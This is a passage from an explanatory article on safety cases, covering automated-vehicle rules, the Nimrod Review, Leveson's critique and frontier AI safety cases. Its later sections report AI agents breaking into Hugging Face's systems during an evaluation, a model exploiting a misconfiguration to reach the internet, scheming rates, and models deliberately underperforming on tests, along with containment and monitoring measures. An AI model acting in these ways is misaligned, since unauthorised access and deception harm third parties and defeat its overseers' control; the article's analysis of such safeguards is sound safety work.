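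According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer needs a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and a safety case showing that the vehicle can safely perform the whole driving task. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report on them. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs also describes draft official guidance that explains the safety-case requirements without adding obligations.

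The forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, but reports differ on when they take effect. WAM gave a date about a month after adoption, while an official told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the version under the 1958 agreement, which normally gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. At the end of 2026, manufacturers were therefore preparing for rules that did not yet bind them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

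The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles, initially in small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year. The manufacturer documents its safety concept, and the authority audits the documents and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer sets its own criterion for acceptable risk, but the regulation gives an indicative figure of 1 death in 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 2 deaths per billion kilometres, less than a third of the American rate in 2013. To support that figure by driving alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three, so it has to rely on other evidence when it applies for approval.

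### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It allows the government to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally", where "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The government has to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details of what evidence is required to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Under a code of practice, companies that run trials are already expected to write a safety case and publish a shortened version.

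The Act also makes it a crime for an authorised company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety. That gives the people who write a safety case a personal reason to be careful about what they claim.

The American road safety regulator does not approve vehicle types before sale. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which an independent assessor would examine a company's safety case and safety management. States can ask for more, and California, which issues its own permits for driverless cars, proposed in 2025 to require a safety case from applicants.

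### A margin written into law

UN Regulation 157 contains a much more specific kind of rule. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and it has been in force since January 2021. One of its requirements concerns a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand, and if

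time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The assumed deceleration is 6 m/s², and the brakes act after a delay of 0.35 s. The system's timing starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking.

For a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s. In that time the gap would shrink by 11.8 m. The depot vehicle's stopping-distance formula gives the same distance for these values: 10 × 0.35 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 11.8 m.

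| Gap when the other car crosses the line | Time to collision | Margin | Must the system avoid a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.50 s | 0.32 s | yes |
| 12 m | 1.20 s | 0.02 s | yes |
| 10 m | 1.00 s | −0.18 s | not under this rule |

A safety filter blocks actions that would make the margin negative. In Regulation 157, by contrast, the requirement does not apply when the margin is negative, because even prompt braking at 6 m/s² could not prevent a collision. With a gap of 10 m, the car would still be closing at 4.7 m/s when it hit the other car.

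A vehicle that passes has avoided the collision in the tests the authority chose. The formula's assumptions limit what can be concluded from a pass. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 m/s², a car with a gap of 12 m hits the other at 3.9 m/s. The rule also does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. Suppose the automated car travels at 16 m/s, the other at 6 m/s, and both can brake at 6 m/s². If the other car brakes to a stop as it crosses the line, the automated car needs a gap of about 24 m, twice what the formula requires.

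A pass also doesn't show how often the system would fail on the road. Even if the authority ran the test 20 times without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision in those conditions would be 14%. Showing that the sensors reliably notice motorcycles or unusual trailers would take far more evidence.

The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the rules due for amendment in June 2026, when the forum also changed about 90 older regulations to clarify how they apply to driverless vehicles. Engineers therefore have to take the constants from the version that applies to their vehicle's approval. The regulation also models a competent human driver, a standard that the new UN rules use too. The modelled driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the brakes come on.

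### Two companies' safety cases

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, have both published their general approach.

Aurora's framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this: the vehicle drives proficiently, it stays safe when something breaks, the company keeps improving it, it withstands foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company itself is trustworthy. A public diagram divides each of these into smaller claims. Aurora completed the safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston before it began driverless deliveries there in 2025. The diagram shows the claims but not the evidence from that route.

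Waymo describes its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, its behaviour on the road, and its daily operation. The safety case's top claim is that no unreasonable risk remains. Waymo puts more weight than Aurora on repeatedly deciding whether a new software release is ready, and on checking how credible each argument and piece of evidence is.

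Margins in the mathematical sense appear at the lower levels of both approaches, if at all. In one set of tests, Waymo's engineers simulated 16 fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with their software. They compared the software with a model of a human who is never impaired or distracted. The software avoided 12 of the crashes and the model avoided 10. This two-crash difference is a kind of margin, but it is small, and the company chose both the benchmark and the test.

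Both companies also use something like a safety filter. Waymo's safety reports describe a separate collision-avoidance system that can brake if the main one fails to, as the monitor does in the two-channel argument. Aurora's engineers describe a planner that proposes and ranks many manoeuvres, and fixed rules, called invariants, that limit which one it can choose. But neither company has published a proof that a permitted action always exists, or the error allowances for its brakes and sensors. An outside reader can therefore judge whether the argument is sensible in outline, but not whether the filter would work.

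### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that had leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had been "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, though a careful study should have found it. When BAE handed over its work, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and it did not tell its customer these figures. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years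 was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Leveson's criticism

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to notice evidence that supports their conclusion and explain away the rest. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and should start while the design can still be changed, because an argument written after that can do little except defend the design.

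One reply is that the bias comes from people and their incentives, so it would affect a checklist too. Someone who wants a system approved can tick a box as easily as write a weak argument, but a written argument at least lets a reviewer see the reasoning. Another reply is to change the method. Authors can search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and UL 4600 requires an independent assessment.

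The Nimrod safety case shows the limits of independent review. QinetiQ was the independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had endorsed the work without properly reading the reports. A reviewer helps only if they have enough time, the authority to say no, and a reason to look for faults.

There is very little controlled evidence for or against safety cases. When Leveson searched the literature, she found opinions and advice on how to write them, but no data on whether they worked. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha coincided with many other reforms, and the Nimrod safety case is a single bad example.

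A trial of whether safety cases reduce serious accidents would be hard to run because such accidents are rare. Suppose a site without a safety case has a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 46 accidents in the group without safety cases. With 500 sites in each group, that would take about 92 years. A more practical experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same design with a few planted hazards, one group with a safety case and the other with a checklist, and compare how many hazards each group found. This would test how well reviewers find hazards, but not whether sites with safety cases have fewer accidents.

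### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Since 2024, several governments and the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have taken an interest in safety cases for these models, mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or a model that deceives its developers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both included safety cases in their safety policies. In 2024, Anthropic also published three sketches of possible safety case components, as exercises about future models rather than arguments for releasing a particular one. One sketch was based on studying a model's internal workings, one on controlling a model that might be hostile, and one on analysing what a model's training rewarded.

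The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published safety case templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The template lists ways an attacker might use the model and gives test tasks that stand in for each. The model's failure at those tasks is the evidence for the claim. Once the model succeeds at them, the argument no longer holds and the developer has to rely on safeguards.

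The law in this area mostly requires documents related to safety cases. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for a report justifying why a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to align its practices with these rules. The framework covers models the company has already deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

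### OpenAI's rules for training runs

A model can also cause harm before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

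The technical part covers three kinds of protection, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports:

- Alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. They should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises tests.
- Containment. They should isolate the model's working environment and use versions of the model itself to look for ways out.
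- Monitoring. A live system should detect misbehaviour and alert a person on call.

The management rules address the problem of bias more directly. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes them. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a weakness that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

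Requiring a dissent is the sort of change Leveson's criticism calls for, although everyone with a veto works for the company whose schedule depends on the run. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the safety case. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines, with new safeguards and no internet access. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from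 research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

Four outside organisations also began to assess OpenAI's models in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so during internal use.
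- The monitors could detect reasoning that leads to it.

Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the same blogger thought the September guidelines would be a large improvement, but that following all of them would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The blogger worried that the guidelines rely on listing risks, since a list can leave something out, and thought an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. Similarly, safety engineers have long collected reports of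 near misses.

### The objections of Feakins, Habli and Morgan

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases began. They support using safety cases for frontier models, but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method.

Their main complaint is that most published proposals start too late, with a finished model, and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing seriously wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. A safety case should begin before the design is fixed, when the developer can still change the training data or choose another architecture, and continue until the system is retired. They warn that if it doesn't reflect how the developer managed risk throughout that time, it can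 become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument.

Feakins and colleagues also find that developers have not settled what counts as a hazard. An influential 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues focuses on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model trained towards the wrong goal might cause small harms in one setting and large ones in another. It is unclear whether the wrong goal counts as a hazard from the start or only once the harm passes the threshold, and who should decide.

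Some of the diagrams also have gaps. AISI's cyberattack template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

Frontier developers lack the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. A car maker can look up how rigorously it must develop a braking system, but no comparable standard sets how often a model may deceive its users.

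One example safety argument covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from existing research on various systems, so the example shows how to organise a safety case but does not demonstrate that any model is safe.

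OpenAI's guidelines, published six months later, partly address the objection about timing by requiring an argument before training continues, but they don't settle how much risk is acceptable.

### Why no margin exists for most of these harms

The cut-in rule works because engineers can measure the gap and closing speed, everyone agrees what a collision is, and simple mechanics links the measurements to the collision. Most of the harms in a frontier safety case have no comparable measurements, no agreed definition, and no simple theory linking the two.

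Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer sets a limit of 50% on a test of laboratory knowledge, and the model scores 40%. The margin of 10 percentage points measures the distance to a limit the developer chose, and nobody knows which score corresponds to a real increase in danger. Better prompting might raise the score to 55%, and a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly.

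Deception is harder still, because it depends on the model's goals, which no instrument measures directly. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of other goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate of 1% in tests carried over to a million real tasks, there would be 10,000 incidents. Their seriousness would depend on the tasks, and developers have no agreed rate to subtract from the limit to get a margin.

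Risk combines probability with severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if severity can be unbounded, even a negligible chance of human extinction would produce an infinite risk. They suggest using a British legal principle under which a developer reduces risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. However, to apply this principle the developer needs some estimate of the improvement, which nobody has.

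*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how developers make these models. Engineers specify what an aircraft's control system should do and then check that it does, but developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. A safety case can't set a limit on an ability that nobody yet knows the model has. A company that builds a product on another firm's model also faces the risk that the supplier will change the model without notice after the company has tested it.

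Lee and colleagues suggest comparing a system with what it replaces when there is no correct answer to measure it against. For example, a government department might use AI to evaluate bids for contracts. If two human panels disagree on 15% of the bids, and the AI disagrees with each panel on 14%, the department could claim that the AI is no worse than another panel. But the panels may share the same blind spots, and no authority ever formally approved them as safe.

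Under the European code of practice, developers should include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the safeguards. Developers choose the margin's units and size, so two companies could both report an appropriate margin without anyone being able to compare the two.

More specific requirements may follow. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements itself. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

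Developers can already write exact constraints for some safeguards. For example, a company could require someone to acknowledge each priority alert within 10 minutes, so a response after 4 minutes would leave a margin of 6 minutes. It could also limit an agent's spending or forbid all internet connections, and enforce either rule with a filter. A safety case can use such constraints as evidence that the safeguards operate. It still needs a separate argument that the monitor raises an alert when the model does something dangerous, and that the model can't cause serious harm within the 10 minutes allowed for a response.
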